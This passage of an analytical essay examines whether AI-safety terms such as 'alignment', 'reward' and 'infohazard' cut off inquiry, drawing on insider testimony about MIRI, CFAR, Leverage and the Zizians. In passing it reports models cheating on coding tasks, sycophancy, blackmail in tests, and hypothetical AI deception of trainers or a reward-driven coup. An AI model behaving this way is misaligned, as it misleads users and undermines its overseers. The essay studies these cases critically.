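In *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (2018), Carroll found no single accepted definition of "AI alignment" in the field's literature. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered one definition that had caught on to some extent. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he calls an AI aligned with a person, H, if it is "trying to do what H wants it to do".

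This definition is about motives. Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant who tries hard to do what H wants. The assistant can be aligned and still misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or buy apples because they think H likes them when H prefers oranges. Moral mistakes don't count against alignment either, because Christiano separates getting an AI to try to do the right thing from working out what the right thing is. He also allows that an aligned AI might build an unaligned one by accident.

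Christiano has also used the word more broadly. In *AI alignment topics*, a note about research he hoped to fund, he says he means building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests". A system that faithfully served one ruthless man would meet the 2018 definition but not this one.

The answer to Borretti's first question, whether humans would be powerless, depends on the kind of definition. If "aligned" means "produces a good future for humanity", and a future in which people have no power is bad, then an aligned AI can't leave people powerless, just as a bachelor can't have a wife. The defender has answered the question without learning anything about machines. The uncertainty remains because someone still has to build an AI that fits the definition and find out whether it does.

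Under Christiano's 2018 definition, a government could replace its tax inspectors, clerks and police with AI systems that are all aligned with their operators, because each sincerely tries to do what the ministers want. The ministers would then no longer need citizens to run the offices or carry out orders, so citizens who object to a policy would have much less to bargain with. Pointing out that the systems are aligned does not answer this objection.

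Some arguments switch between the two meanings, which philosophers call equivocation. A speaker might say that today's models follow instructions much better than earlier ones, so researchers are making progress on alignment, and that if this continues we will have an aligned superintelligence. The speaker might then conclude that such a machine would care about human agency, so nobody needs to worry about losing power. The argument begins with obedience to an operator and ends with the good of humanity, but the speaker has given no reason to think the first leads to the second. A listener can usually expose the switch by asking whom the AI is aligned with.

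Some people do give a reason. In one online discussion, a contributor argued that AI that obeys its users would soon lead to AI that serves people's considered wishes, because users would want this and ask for it. A dictator might ask for something else, but the contributor, unlike the speaker in the last paragraph, made a prediction that could turn out to be false.

Christiano acknowledged that his narrow definition leaves a lot out. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he said his 10 per cent risk estimate excluded most of the things people normally worry about. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he used the more specific label "intent alignment". His 2018 post explained that he wanted a term for this one problem so that people could distinguish it from others, such as "solving philosophy". So he meant the definition to separate the hard moral questions from the engineering, whereas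 Borretti complains that people use the word to avoid those questions.

The phrase "real alignment" fits a pattern that the American philosopher Charles Stevenson described in his 1938 article "Persuasive Definitions". A persuasive definition gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning while keeping its emotional force, so people's approval shifts to something new. In Stevenson's example, a community admires "culture", meaning wide reading and knowledge of the arts. Someone then announces that true culture is imaginative sensitivity, hoping the community will admire that instead. Stevenson noticed that the words "true" and "real" often introduce such definitions. "Alignment" can be redefined in the same way, since hardly anyone wants a misaligned AI. A listener who approves of alignment because it makes chatbots more useful may still approve when "real alignment" is redefined to include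 rule by machines.

### Powerless people and obedient machines

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues examined both of Borretti's questions at length in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), nineteen months before his essay. They define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, and they apply the word to economies and states as well as to AI. In their view, these institutions serve people fairly well today because they need people. Consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the American economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. States depend on taxpayers and officials, and on soldiers who can refuse an order.

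If machines do all this work, the state has less reason to look after its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to governments that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Taxing the AI companies to pay everyone an income, the obvious remedy, would make people depend on a state that no longer needs them. Competition also pushes firms and countries to give up human control, because those that keep humans in charge may lose to those that don't.

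The paper states that "methods of aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are not sufficient". People could lose their influence even if each AI followed its instructions exactly. The paper also acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this, or even an attractive picture of how people could keep real influence alongside very capable machines. Anyone who thought the word "alignment" answered every objection would have had no reason to write the paper. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* is more pessimistic and treats such a loss of power as the default outcome even if developers "solve alignment" to a given user.

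Others in the field disagree. In an exchange on LessWrong, a sceptic argued that people whose AIs really do what they want will ask those AIs for warnings and advice, and will use them to keep their power. On this view, the real dangers are misaligned AI and a small group of humans seizing control. The sceptic added that handing control to well-aligned AIs would be good, because they would be more competent and better motivated than people. This is very close to the reply Borretti describes.

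A defender of the paper challenged the sceptic by asking whom the AIs would be aligned with. If they served the state as an institution, its leaders might end up like the British king, who has almost no say over the taxes officials collect in his name. If they served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship. The defender then distinguished AI that does what its developer wants from AI that does what humanity would want on reflection, and said only the second kind would rule out the paper's scenario. The sceptic found the distinction useful but still disagreed. Another participant objected that kings had lost their power through wars and beheadings, so the comparison suggested an open struggle more than a quiet decline.

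Jedlička criticised the paper on sociological grounds in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), published in the same month as Borretti's essay. He says that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without much opposition, and that their feedback loops only make matters worse. He expects people to organise and fight over AI, perhaps well before it becomes very powerful, and thinks this could change how the technology develops. Kulveit and colleagues had considered whether people would notice the danger and stop it, but they thought economic pressure would spread into politics and culture and weaken the resistance. A reader can agree with either side without first deciding what "aligned" means.

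### Uses of the word that a model can fail

Engineers also use "alignment" in ways that allow them to conclude that a model is not aligned. Yudkowsky and Soares's list of misbehaviour includes Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks and OpenAI's ChatGPT becoming extremely sycophantic after an update. A programmer who wants a working program but gets one that only appears to work has some evidence that the model is not aligned with them in Christiano's sense.

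Christiano concedes that it is unclear how words such as "motive" apply to an AI, and calls his own definition extremely imprecise. But a model's later behavior can still be evidence against a developer's claim that it is aligned in this sense, though not conclusive evidence, since the model may have misunderstood the task. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* lists conditions for success. One is that people can get a significant share of the benefits from superintelligent agents, so a company that kept its AI safe by locking it away unused would not have solved the problem.

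Borretti is right about the broad meaning. Anyone who says that an aligned superintelligence would protect democracy still has to explain who gives it instructions and what happens when they abuse their position. But he mistakenly treats this as a flaw in every use of the word. The narrower uses leave his questions open, and people in the field have spent years on those questions. Calling the word a thought-terminating cliché in Lifton's sense would also require evidence, which his essay lacks, about how often people with influence over AI give the answer he describes and what happens to those who challenge it.

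### Names that assume the answer

A name can also mislead by presenting an attempt as a success. A company that calls its training method "alignment" suggests that the method works. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized programmers for a similar habit of giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called "wishful mnemonics". He said that such a programmer was begging the question and was likely to mislead himself most of all. He suggested calling the program's main loop "G0034" and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 understood anything, or using a name that described what the code did, such as "NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later used McDermott's phrase in her list of fallacies about AI, as *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts.

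McDermott was criticising enthusiasts who made their programs sound cleverer than they were. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, has made the same complaint about people who fear AI. His post *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024) quotes McDermott's memo and lists more than twenty suspect terms, including "agent", "utility", "power-seeking" and "optimization pressure".

"Reward" is the clearest example of the problem. In reinforcement learning, developers score what a system does, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is a tool for changing the system, and whether the changed system will care about scores at all is a separate question. Turner thinks it probably won't. But engineers call the score a reward, which makes it sound like something the system wants, as a dog wants a biscuit. The word makes it easy to imagine an AI that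 would take over the world to get more reward, and a writer who relies on it may never notice the question of whether the system would care.

Turner estimates that he lost about 3,000 hours to confusions of this kind. He concludes that the argument for expecting disastrous AI accidents depends largely on "subtle word games", and advises readers not to trust the community's concepts, or him, without checking.

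Many commenters agreed that the terms are suggestive, but some denied that the case for risk depends on them. One discussed an argument by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a powerful AI eventually finds that a coup would bring it the most reward. The commenter said the argument would be just as good if "reward" were replaced with "thing that resulted in reinforcement". Turner thought that without the word it would be harder to justify singling out this goal from the many others the AI might have learned. They did not agree, but rewriting the argument is a good way to find out who is right, because any extra premise the new version needs was implicit in the old word.

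Other commenters added more suspect terms, such as "subagent" and "myopic". One observed that most of the suspect words concern agency, which seems to be where reasoning gets careless. Another compared people who fear "goal-directed optimizers" to someone who points at a blank part of a map and says a dragon is there, then admits to not knowing what a dragon is. A third replied that AI agents already pursue the goals that users give them in ordinary language.

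One commenter objected to policing words at all. This person uses "expectation" for a weighted average without imagining a mind that expects anything, and did not want to prove this every time. They suggested waiting until somebody reasons badly and then pointing out the mistake. Turner answered that he had already talked to people who used words he thought were bad, and had found mistakes in their reasoning that matched the words. Someone else feared that his long technical substitutes would make researchers feel they knew what they were talking about, when nobody has a good general definition of a belief or an agent.

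One commenter, who thinks experienced researchers seldom make these mistakes, blamed the way the field recruits. The commenter said that very junior people bring in even more junior people, and that detailed arguments turn into analogies along the way. This is plausible, but it rests on one insider's conversations, and Turner objected that some experienced people had invented the terms and still used them. Even if the commenter is right, the vocabulary does the most damage to new researchers, who are least able to notice when it misleads them, and Turner was especially worried about them.

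According to another comment, many of the suggestive names came from universities and companies, and LessWrong's mistake was to adopt them uncritically. This suggests the problem is not as specific to AI safety as it might seem. "Reward", "agent" and "learning" are used throughout machine learning, so they are hard to describe as a sect's private language, though they may well mislead people in the wider field too.

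### Theories that fit any evidence

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make another accusation, that no evidence could refute the field's predictions of doom. They have an interest in whether this is true, because they founded Mechanize, a company whose critics tell them its work will destroy the world. They criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's theory that current training methods produce minds with alien preferences, and that these minds will kill everyone once they are powerful enough.

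When a model misbehaves, Yudkowsky and Soares count this as support for their theory. When it is friendly, they reply that its developers trained it to sound friendly, so we can learn little from this about what is going on inside. Barnett and his colleagues compare this to suspecting that someone who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The baker could have that motive or many others, but they think it would be silly to believe in the poison without specific evidence.

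A rule of probability helps to show how far this complaint goes. Let H be the alien-preferences theory, and let E be the discovery that a model has done something like blackmail. Before anyone looks, a person's confidence in H should equal the average of what it would be after each result, weighted by how likely each result is:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

If finding blackmail would make the theory more probable, then failing to find it must make the theory less probable, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose, for illustration, that testers would have a 20 per cent chance of catching blackmail if the theory were true and a 5 per cent chance if it were false. Catching it would multiply the theory's odds by four, while finding nothing would multiply them by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore give good behaviour less weight than bad, but they must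 give it some. They say only that a model's friendly talk is "not very much evidence", which is consistent with this rule.

Their critics' argument has a similar weakness. Barnett and his colleagues point out that the misbehaviour on the list, such as blackmail and antisemitism, is typical of humans, and say that a theory of "human drives" explains it better. But humans have done almost every bad thing one can think of, so it is hard to see what would count against that theory either. The essay also argues that experience contradicts Yudkowsky and Soares, because millions of people use AI systems daily and hardly ever catch one plotting murder. If that is evidence against their theory, then the theory is falsifiable. The essay's complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's conduct is stronger. It says that they failed to predict how easily developers could make language models behave well, and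 then claimed that their views had always been compatible with it.

The rest of the essay is an ordinary disagreement about how AI works. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution gave humans tastes nobody could have predicted, such as a love of ice cream, and that training will do the same to AI. Barnett and his colleagues reply that evolution acts only on genes, which don't record what an animal learns in its lifetime. They argue that gradient descent, the procedure for training neural networks, directly adjusts all the connections, so it should shape an AI's motives much more closely.

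Barnett and his colleagues reject the claim that engineers will get only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI is at first too weak to kill everyone and later too strong to stop, and that tests done before the change cannot settle what happens after it. This part of their theory is the hardest to test, since any reassuring result will have come from an AI that was still weak. Barnett and his colleagues expect many stages in between, and give Microsoft as an example of something that nobody can simply switch off but that cannot take over the world. If AI passes through such stages, engineers will be able to learn from its failures.

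When someone posted the essay on a forum for effective altruists, one reader replied that Yudkowsky had already anticipated people who accept only empirical evidence, and linked to an entry on "logical rudeness". When asked what other kind of evidence the essay had neglected, the reader only quoted its remarks about the lack of empirical evidence, so in this case a label and a link did replace an argument.

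Another reader argued that if a person can already think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a more capable AI might think of it too, so it proves little that today's models don't. This reader added that when researchers produce such deception in an experiment, sceptics dismiss the set-up as artificial. A third reader thought the word "alien" was a distraction, since a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous enough.

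*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts some of the reasoning in Yudkowsky and Soares's book but not their confidence. It describes how things might go well, for example if developers first built an AI as trustworthy as the best humans and then directed it to solve the remaining problems. Yudkowsky and Soares may have good answers, but the objection shows that a reader can find a particular step in their argument and deny it.

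One commenter on the forum offered to bet up to $10,000 against the early arrival of very powerful AI. To bet, both sides must say in advance what would prove them wrong, which is what Barnett and his colleagues were asking for. Nobody can collect on a bet about human extinction, so bets have to be about events that would come before it.

### The feeling of having understood

In "The Seductions of Clarity" (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen suggests why people stop inquiring when they reach such words. Nobody has time to investigate everything, he argues, so people take a feeling of clarity as a sign that they have thought enough. He calls this a "thought-terminating heuristic". The feeling normally comes with real understanding, which makes things easier to classify and explain. But a system of ideas can provide the same ease without being true, and then people stop inquiring too soon.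 Nguyen's examples are conspiracy theories and the numerical targets that bureaucracies set.

The broad sense of "aligned" lets people answer questions about democracy, work or war without knowing much about any of them. "Alien preferences" can be just as convenient for someone who uses it to explain every news story about a chatbot, and so can "thought-terminating cliché" for a critic who wants to dismiss a whole field quickly.

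Nguyen's account doesn't fit the researchers who say they are confused. Turner pokes fun at colleagues who say they are worried about goal-directed optimizers, aren't sure exactly what these are, and plan to work on "deconfusion", but these colleagues haven't mistaken a name for an explanation. Christiano likewise thought researchers might have to make significant progress on the problem before anyone knew whether "alignment" corresponded to a precise concept. The account is more likely to fit people who learned the words second-hand, like the junior recruits in the comments on Turner's post. A teacher could check by asking them to explain what an aligned AI is without using the word "aligned", and to say whose wishes it would follow and whether it would still follow them if they were terrible.

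## Testimony and questionnaires from people who were inside

Borretti's two exchanges about "alignment" have no named speakers. Former insiders can give better evidence, because they can report who used a word, to whom, and what happened next. Several have published accounts since 2021, but they write mostly about secrecy, isolation, exhaustion and, in a few cases, psychosis, and only a little about language. These problems can arise in a group that has no special vocabulary, so we can learn little about vocabulary from most of this testimony.

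### Jessica Taylor's years around MIRI

Jessica Taylor worked from 2015 to 2017 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley research organisation that Yudkowsky founded. She was also part of the circle around the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clearer thinking. A few months after leaving MIRI, she had a psychotic break, following a psychedelic trip and several nights without sleep, and spent some weeks in psychiatric care. She described this in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021).

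She complains mainly about secrecy. Researchers were not supposed to ask one another what they were working on, because anyone on a secret project would have to admit it. People also discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when human-level AI would arrive, saying that open discussion among rationalists would make it arrive sooner. These restrictions on information are closer to what Lifton called milieu control than to loaded language.

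The clearest case of a word being used to close a question involves "meta-rationality", roughly the skill of judging how far to trust one's own reasoning against other people's. Taylor doubted that human-level AI was coming soon, and someone in the community told her that to think so, she must believe she was better at meta-rationality than Yudkowsky. This changed the subject from AI to her vanity, and any evidence she offered would only make her look vainer. In ordinary words, the remark means "Yudkowsky is cleverer than you, so agree with him", which people who prize independent thought would be embarrassed to say. Taylor later added that Yudkowsky himself would firmly reject this reasoning.

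People around CFAR used the programmer's word "debugging" for helping someone find the faults in their own thinking. According to Taylor, a person with more standing could tell a junior one that she was being "defensive", but would not accept the same remark in return. She had also heard that CFAR mixed these sessions with disputes about who should stay in the organisation. Someone whose objection to a decision is called defensiveness is in much the same position as Lifton's student with his "thought problems". Taylor points out that ordinary therapy has this imbalance too, though therapists usually treat strangers rather than their own staff.

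She seems to have feared the word "crazy" most. She thought people would call her crazy for saying that a person's "aura" was no vaguer an idea than their "charisma", and she heard them call Ben Hoffman crazy, who had criticised effective altruism. A person called crazy can't easily deny it convincingly, and nobody then has to discuss what they said. But no AI safety researcher coined the word, and bullies in other workplaces use it too.

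Taylor makes no such complaint about "alignment" or "existential risk". She writes of "the alignment problem" throughout her criticism of MIRI, and she published forecasts about AI after she left. Using the field's ordinary vocabulary did not stop her from criticising it, although she took four years to do so publicly, and she says this was mainly out of fear.

She also disagrees with people who read her story as one about a cult. She thinks ordinary companies often do similar damage, especially to managers, and that the details matter more than the label. She doesn't regret choosing MIRI over a job at Google.

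### What other people remembered

In a comment on Taylor's post, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected that she had left out the real cause of her breakdown. He blamed the circle around Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI, for hers and several others. He said its members used hard conversations and drugs to try to "jailbreak" people, that is, to free them from a corrupt and conformist society.

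Alexander had taken the word "jailbreak" from the blog of someone else, known as Ziz, and said he didn't know whether Vassar used it. It sounds like the kind of word Lifton had in mind, but Alexander's first comment is poor evidence that it was the main term in a private language of Vassar's. Zack Davis, who had corresponded with Vassar for years, searched his emails and found no case of Vassar writing it. Taylor had heard Vassar use it only when talking about Ziz. Vassar disputed the wider accusation. After speaking to him, Alexander wrote that Vassar might not have been a central member of the group in which the breakdowns occurred, though he still suspected that some of Vassar's ideas had played a part.

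Taylor answered with a longer essay, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), in which she said that Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, had influenced her state of mind more than Vassar had. In a long reply, Soares agreed that she had felt coerced, but said that many of her claims were oddly distorted versions of something true.

Taylor and Soares remembered a remark about artificial general intelligence (AGI) differently. Taylor remembered Soares telling her that the pieces needed to build AGI were probably already out there, that it would be dangerous to say more, and that she could work it out for herself. She took this as a hint that he knew how to build it. Soares recalled an argument in which she was confident that AGI was far off, and he said in exasperation that for all anyone knew the missing ideas were already in print. As for working it out, he thought he had been recommending a regular exercise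 in which researchers try to sketch a program for a safe AI, assuming unlimited computing power, to find out where they are confused. He guessed that he had used some shorthand for the exercise and that she had taken it literally.

If he is right, the shorthand didn't help colleagues understand each other quickly, as jargon is supposed to, because two people with the same vocabulary left the same conversation with different beliefs about whether one of them could build an extremely dangerous machine. This differs from Lifton's worry, which was about phrases that everyone understands too easily. Taylor corrected her essay to include his version, but maintained that her reading had been reasonable at the time.

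Soares was also asked why he used the word "hellscapes", meaning futures worse than extinction. He said that he had mentioned them only in passing, and had chosen the vivid word because he disliked being pressed to talk about robot vacuum cleaners that break lamps so that established AI researchers would take the field seriously. He still thought this was a bad reason for mild language, but he had since learned a better one, which is that frank talk of vast disasters might trigger psychosis in people prone to it. His answer suggests that a word's emotional force may do harm even when nobody uses it to end an argument.

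The mildest word in the dispute, "excited", may be the most damaging to MIRI. It is everyday corporate language rather than jargon, but it misled readers when MIRI's blog used it about OpenAI, because Soares had serious worries about the company. Taylor told him in 2017 that this was misleading, and she remembers him answering that "excited" could describe the strength of a feeling without saying that the feeling was pleasant. In his reply, Soares compared it to the excitement of an adventure film just before things go wrong. He said he had been trying to be polite on behalf of an organisation, and that he now thought anything less than full candour had been a mistake.

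Another commenter went through Taylor's essay claim by claim and complained that she kept presenting inferences as events. Taylor changed several passages in response. But Anna Salamon, who had led CFAR, gave some support to Taylor's account on the central matter of secrecy. Salamon wrote that she had been more manipulative than she let on in choosing what to say, and had hoarded information to have more control over people.

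### "Infohazard"

"Infohazard" is the hardest of the field's terms to defend. It is short for "information hazard", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in a 2011 paper. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* quotes his definition of it as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". This is very broad. In one of Bostrom's examples, a rival job applicant knows more than you and gets the job. The rival's knowledge harmed you, so it was a hazard to you, but nobody would say that the rival should have stayed ignorant. By the same reasoning, news of a manager's mistake is an information hazard to the manager.

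In conversation, though, people usually take "infohazard" to mean information that everyone should want to keep quiet. A speaker can therefore use the broad definition to label something an infohazard and the narrow one to ask others to keep it secret. People make the same kind of switch with "alignment".

Earlier in the same month as her second essay, Taylor had made the related argument that information is most often harmful where people's interests conflict, so a community that constantly needs the word probably has conflicts it isn't admitting. One reply was that English already has the word "secret" for something A would rather B didn't know, and that the technical term should be kept for the stranger case in which knowing a fact harms the person who knows it. Taylor answered that Bostrom's definition includes ordinary secrets, so people who use his term can't simply assume they mean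 something nobler.

Yudkowsky (2022), the community's best-known founder, also wanted the narrower use in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*. He imagined a cheap way of making nuclear weapons from household materials. Knowing the method would not hurt you, and might even help you, but society would much rather nobody knew it. The genetic sequence of smallpox is a real example. He didn't want people to publish such information, but he thought members of the community shouldn't call it an infohazard, which was one of their favourite words.

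Taylor describes two uses of the concept of an "infohazard" that worried her. At MIRI, people kept back some mathematics about extortion, in which agents commit themselves in advance to carrying out threats. They said spreading it would have bad consequences, but mostly did not say what these were. The other case comes from outside MIRI. Ziz, whose followers later became notorious, made Taylor promise secrecy before telling her how a member of their extended circle had come to die by suicide. The reason for the secrecy was an "infohazard", a theory about the two halves of the brain, which Ziz later published on a blog in an "Infohazardous Glossary". Taylor told a friend, decided she had done wrong, and asked the friend not to repeat it. She realised only years later that the word had helped to hide the circumstances of a death.

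The commenter who disputed much of Taylor's essay allowed that Ziz's circle might have concealed something in this one case. But Taylor had written of many people concealing such things, and the commenter saw no sign of that. People generally dislike discussing suicide, even without a doctrine that discourages it. Taylor suggested a "passive distributed conspiracy", in which people merely direct attention elsewhere. The commenter asked how anyone could distinguish this from people not talking about the suicide of someone they hardly knew, and Taylor did not suggest a way.

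Soares replied to the complaint about MIRI by saying that the secrecy had started with the researchers. Several of them had wanted to work privately, and the staff then kept debating whether a person could even reveal who was on a project. He had told them to bring any problems to him so that they could get back to their research. He said that only the default had changed and that Taylor had remained free to publish her own work. This makes the policy sound less sinister, but a researcher who thought that publishing might help to end the world would not have felt very free to publish.

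How does "infohazard" do on the four questions?

"Infohazard" is easy to restate in plain words, and doing so helps because people who use the term don't have to say which reason for silence they mean. "This would tell a terrorist how to grow a virus", "this might upset you" and "this would embarrass the director" are three different reasons, and only the first is obviously a good one.

Anyone can say "I don't think this is dangerous", but they can't argue for it without knowing what the information is. Taylor says MIRI made extraordinary claims about its importance, withheld the evidence for them as dangerous, and then withheld the evidence that would have shown whether the withholding was justified. That leaves a sceptic with nothing specific to dispute. The sceptic may still be wrong, since people guarding a real danger would have to behave in much the same way. Showing the material to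 a sceptic whom both sides trust would resolve the dispute, but it takes considerable effort, and the word makes it easy to avoid making that effort.

People have argued about the concept of information hazards, or infohazards, for years. *Information hazards*, LessWrong's index page for the subject, lists posts from 2020 to 2022 that question the forum's own policy, ask for a better one for AI, or attack the word itself. Conjecture, an AI safety company, published its internal rules after noticing that people wrote a great deal about infohazards but seldom turned it into a policy anyone could follow. Once a particular item is withheld as an infohazard, however, open discussion of it is supposed to end. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts infohazards among the main obstacles to good reasoning about engineered pandemics, a subject where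 the need for secrecy is about as strong as it ever gets.

*Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack* describes a harm from secrecy that may be justified when the secret is the recipe for a virus, but is much harder to justify for AI in general. One contributor to the same forum argued that practically any idea about AI could be dangerous and should stay in private conversations between trusted alignment researchers. If everyone did this, the public could no longer check whether those researchers deserved the trust.

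Finally, the word is a judgment as well as a description, because calling something a "hazard" asserts a danger that a critic may want to dispute. Taylor thinks it can also work as an advertisement, since readers would expect something more powerful and forbidden from a page called "Infohazardous Glossary" than from one called "Some theories about sleep".

"Infohazard" comes closer to Lifton's description than "alignment" does, mainly on the question of denial. But a speaker can use the word without cutting off anyone's thinking by explaining who would be harmed and how, and letting one doubter look at the material. Taylor's complaint about the mathematics of extortion is that nobody did this for her.

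### Groups with words of their own

A critic might still say that the general vocabulary of AI safety prepares people for worse groups. Accounts of those groups are some evidence about this, because they show which words the groups used.

Leverage Research was a small organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area that studied psychology and hoped to transform the world. It had links to effective altruism but was never mainly an AI safety group. A former member, Zoe Curzi, described it in *My Experience with Leverage Research* (2021), which prompted Taylor to write about MIRI. In passages Taylor quotes, Curzi remembers being convinced there that her feelings didn't matter, and a supervisor confiding that the founder, Geoff Anders, was probably the greatest philosopher who had ever lived. Staff worked on each other's minds, and they often lived with the people they worked on or made decisions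 about their funding.

Brennan spoke to ten people for the article on rationalist cults, including some from Leverage, and learned more about Leverage's language. Its researchers had a "Connection Theory" of how goals and beliefs fit together in a mind, and they called drawing diagrams of people's minds "charting". In "belief reporting", a person firmly intended to tell the truth and then announced what he "really" believed. Someone who reported that he didn't love his partner might leave her, even if he was only annoyed with her that day.

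This is a good example of Lifton's constriction. In ordinary English, a man who says "I don't love her" can add that he was angry, or that he isn't sure, and his friends will probably believe him. Once the group calls the sentence a "belief report", his second thoughts look like a retreat from the truth. The rule about what the sentence proves does more harm than the term itself, but the term makes the rule easy to apply.

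Leverage's researchers came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny expressions and other signals nobody consciously notices, and at first they called these processes "demons" as a metaphor. Many of them eventually came to believe that the occult was real. Deciding whose turn it was to buy groceries could mean working around a colleague's beliefs about magic, and in the end factions fought each other with rituals. Turner's complaint about "reward" was that a suggestive name can introduce a belief no one has argued for. Something similar seems to have happened here, though prolonged conflict and isolation also contributed.

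An acquaintance of Taylor's from Leverage credited Anders with ending the original group when he realised he was out of his depth. Several of Brennan's interviewees said that experiences varied greatly between Leverage's research groups, and that those with outside goals, such as starting a cryptocurrency, stayed fairly normal. Leverage later published an inquiry into the period, which reported a few very bad experiences among many good ones. Leverage had an interest in the result, but the findings agree with Brennan's.

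Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, took its framework from a roleplaying game called *Mage: The Ascension*. Its leader, Brent Dill, taught that people do everything for hidden selfish reasons. He would find a selfish motive in any choice an outsider made, and might make one up if none was visible. One former member thought this way of talking did more harm than the sexual misconduct or the pressure to take drugs, because it took so long afterwards to trust anybody. The theory has nothing to do with AI, but it fails the question about denial as badly as "bourgeois mentality" did, because no kindness could count as evidence against it.

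The Zizians, the violent splinter group around Ziz, borrowed more from the rationalists. They believed that each half of the brain held a separate person, and they called telling the two apart "debucketing". According to Taylor's summary, a half might be "good", meaning it cared about all sentient life, or "TDT", meaning it was selfish but willing to cooperate with similar minds. On LessWrong, those initials stand for timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's proposal for how a rational agent should choose. The Zizians had turned the name of a piece of mathematics into a kind of moral diagnosis, though hundreds of other people have discussed the mathematics without doing so.

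Brennan thinks the group's violence followed from its beliefs, in particular an obscure version of decision theory under which one should always escalate when threatened. Members had argued for it coherently long before anyone was hurt. Maximilian Snyder, who allegedly murdered a witness against the group, seems to have had little contact with Ziz beyond reading her blog. If so, neither sleeplessness nor pressure from housemates could explain the alleged murder, and her writing becomes a more important part of the explanation. But a doctrine about threats can also persuade people when it is written in plain words. Brennan also warns that the group has no former members to interview, so anything outsiders say about its inner life is partly a guess.

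Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that beliefs were the main problem and that isolation made it worse. Hardly any blamed vocabulary. They described a theory of psychology, a theory of decisions, and ten-hour conversations about whether taking the last crisp was a betrayal.

One of the happier accounts comes from Mike Blume, who was depressed and unemployed when he came to Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He would tell himself that the "lightcone", meaning the whole future of the observable universe, depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. He learned, recovered, and now works as a programmer. This was a very inflated way to describe getting up, and a scrupulous person in a worse house might have found it crushing. It was harmless at Benton House because the task was limited and the people around him were helping him to become independent.

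Ellen Huet's report for Bloomberg Businessweek, *The Real-Life Consequences of Silicon Valley's AI Obsession* (2023), concerns the mainstream community more directly. It is mostly about women who said that men in the rationalist and effective altruist scene had harassed or abused them, but Huet also reported that people in the scene called outsiders "normies" and "NPCs". An NPC, or non-player character, is a video game character that the computer controls, so the word suggests that outsiders have no minds of their own and gives a reason to dismiss in advance whatever they say.

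Calling people "NPCs" is contemptuous, and it would make it easier to dismiss a worried parent or a sceptical journalist. But gamers and political trolls had been using the term for years, and Huet's report can't show how many rationalists used it or how often. After the report appeared, people on the Effective Altruism Forum said much less about the slang than about the abuse. They argued about how common the abuse was, and some pointed out that the community had already banned several of the men concerned.

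### How much weight the accounts can bear

The same person often appears in several accounts. Taylor wrote two of them, spoke to Brennan, and features in Huet's report and in Weiss-Blatt's essay on rationality. Brennan's interviewees included former partners and the father of a friend of Brennan's child. Brennan discloses these ties, and they probably helped people speak more freely, but several articles may rest on a few dozen people who know each other.

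Taylor was writing about events four years earlier, some of which happened while she was losing touch with reality. She used Curzi's headings to organise her memories and said that having another person's account to prompt them helped. Such a prompt can bring back true memories but can also make two accounts look more alike than the events were. She and Soares both warned that their memories might be wrong.

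The people who write these accounts are also self-selected. Those who had dull, pleasant jobs at MIRI have little reason to write about them at length, and those who are still there may have reasons to keep quiet. Nobody has asked a random sample of AI safety researchers whether a colleague has ever used a term to shut them up, or put the same question to economists or nurses. One of Brennan's interviewees thought that rationalists might be no more dysfunctional than anybody else, just dysfunctional in more interesting ways, and without a comparison group, this could easily be right.

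### Questionnaires about group control

Psychologists have tried to measure what such accounts describe. The best-known questionnaire is the Group Psychological Abuse Scale, which William Chambers, Michael Langone, Arthur Dole and James Grice published in 1994. They asked 308 former members of 101 groups how well each of 112 statements described their group. They then used factor analysis, which finds statements that people tend to rate alike, and kept 28 statements, seven each on compliance, exploitation, mind control and anxious dependency. Each answer scores from 1 to 5, so totals run from 28 to 140.

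None of the statements is about special vocabulary. The nearest is about whether the group teaches exercises, such as chanting or meditation, to push doubts out of the mind. Another is about whether members can think as critically as they could before they joined. This is what Lifton wanted to know, but respondents must judge it without any test. A group could therefore use extremely loaded language without adding to its score.

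Some statements also assume what the scale is supposed to measure. One says that the group uses "mind control", a phrase that former members may well have learned from the counsellors and books that helped them to leave. A person who agrees may be reporting a theory more than an observation. This matters because everyone in the original sample had left a group, and Langone directed an organisation that warned the public about cults.

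The scale can separate some groups from others. In a later comparison, Langone found that former members of the Boston Church of Christ, a strict church that recruited students, scored their church much higher than former Catholics or graduates of an ordinary Christian student fellowship scored theirs. The difference is too large to dismiss as the usual bitterness of people who leave a religion. But the scores still rely on former members' accounts, and they don't show which of the church's practices did the harm.

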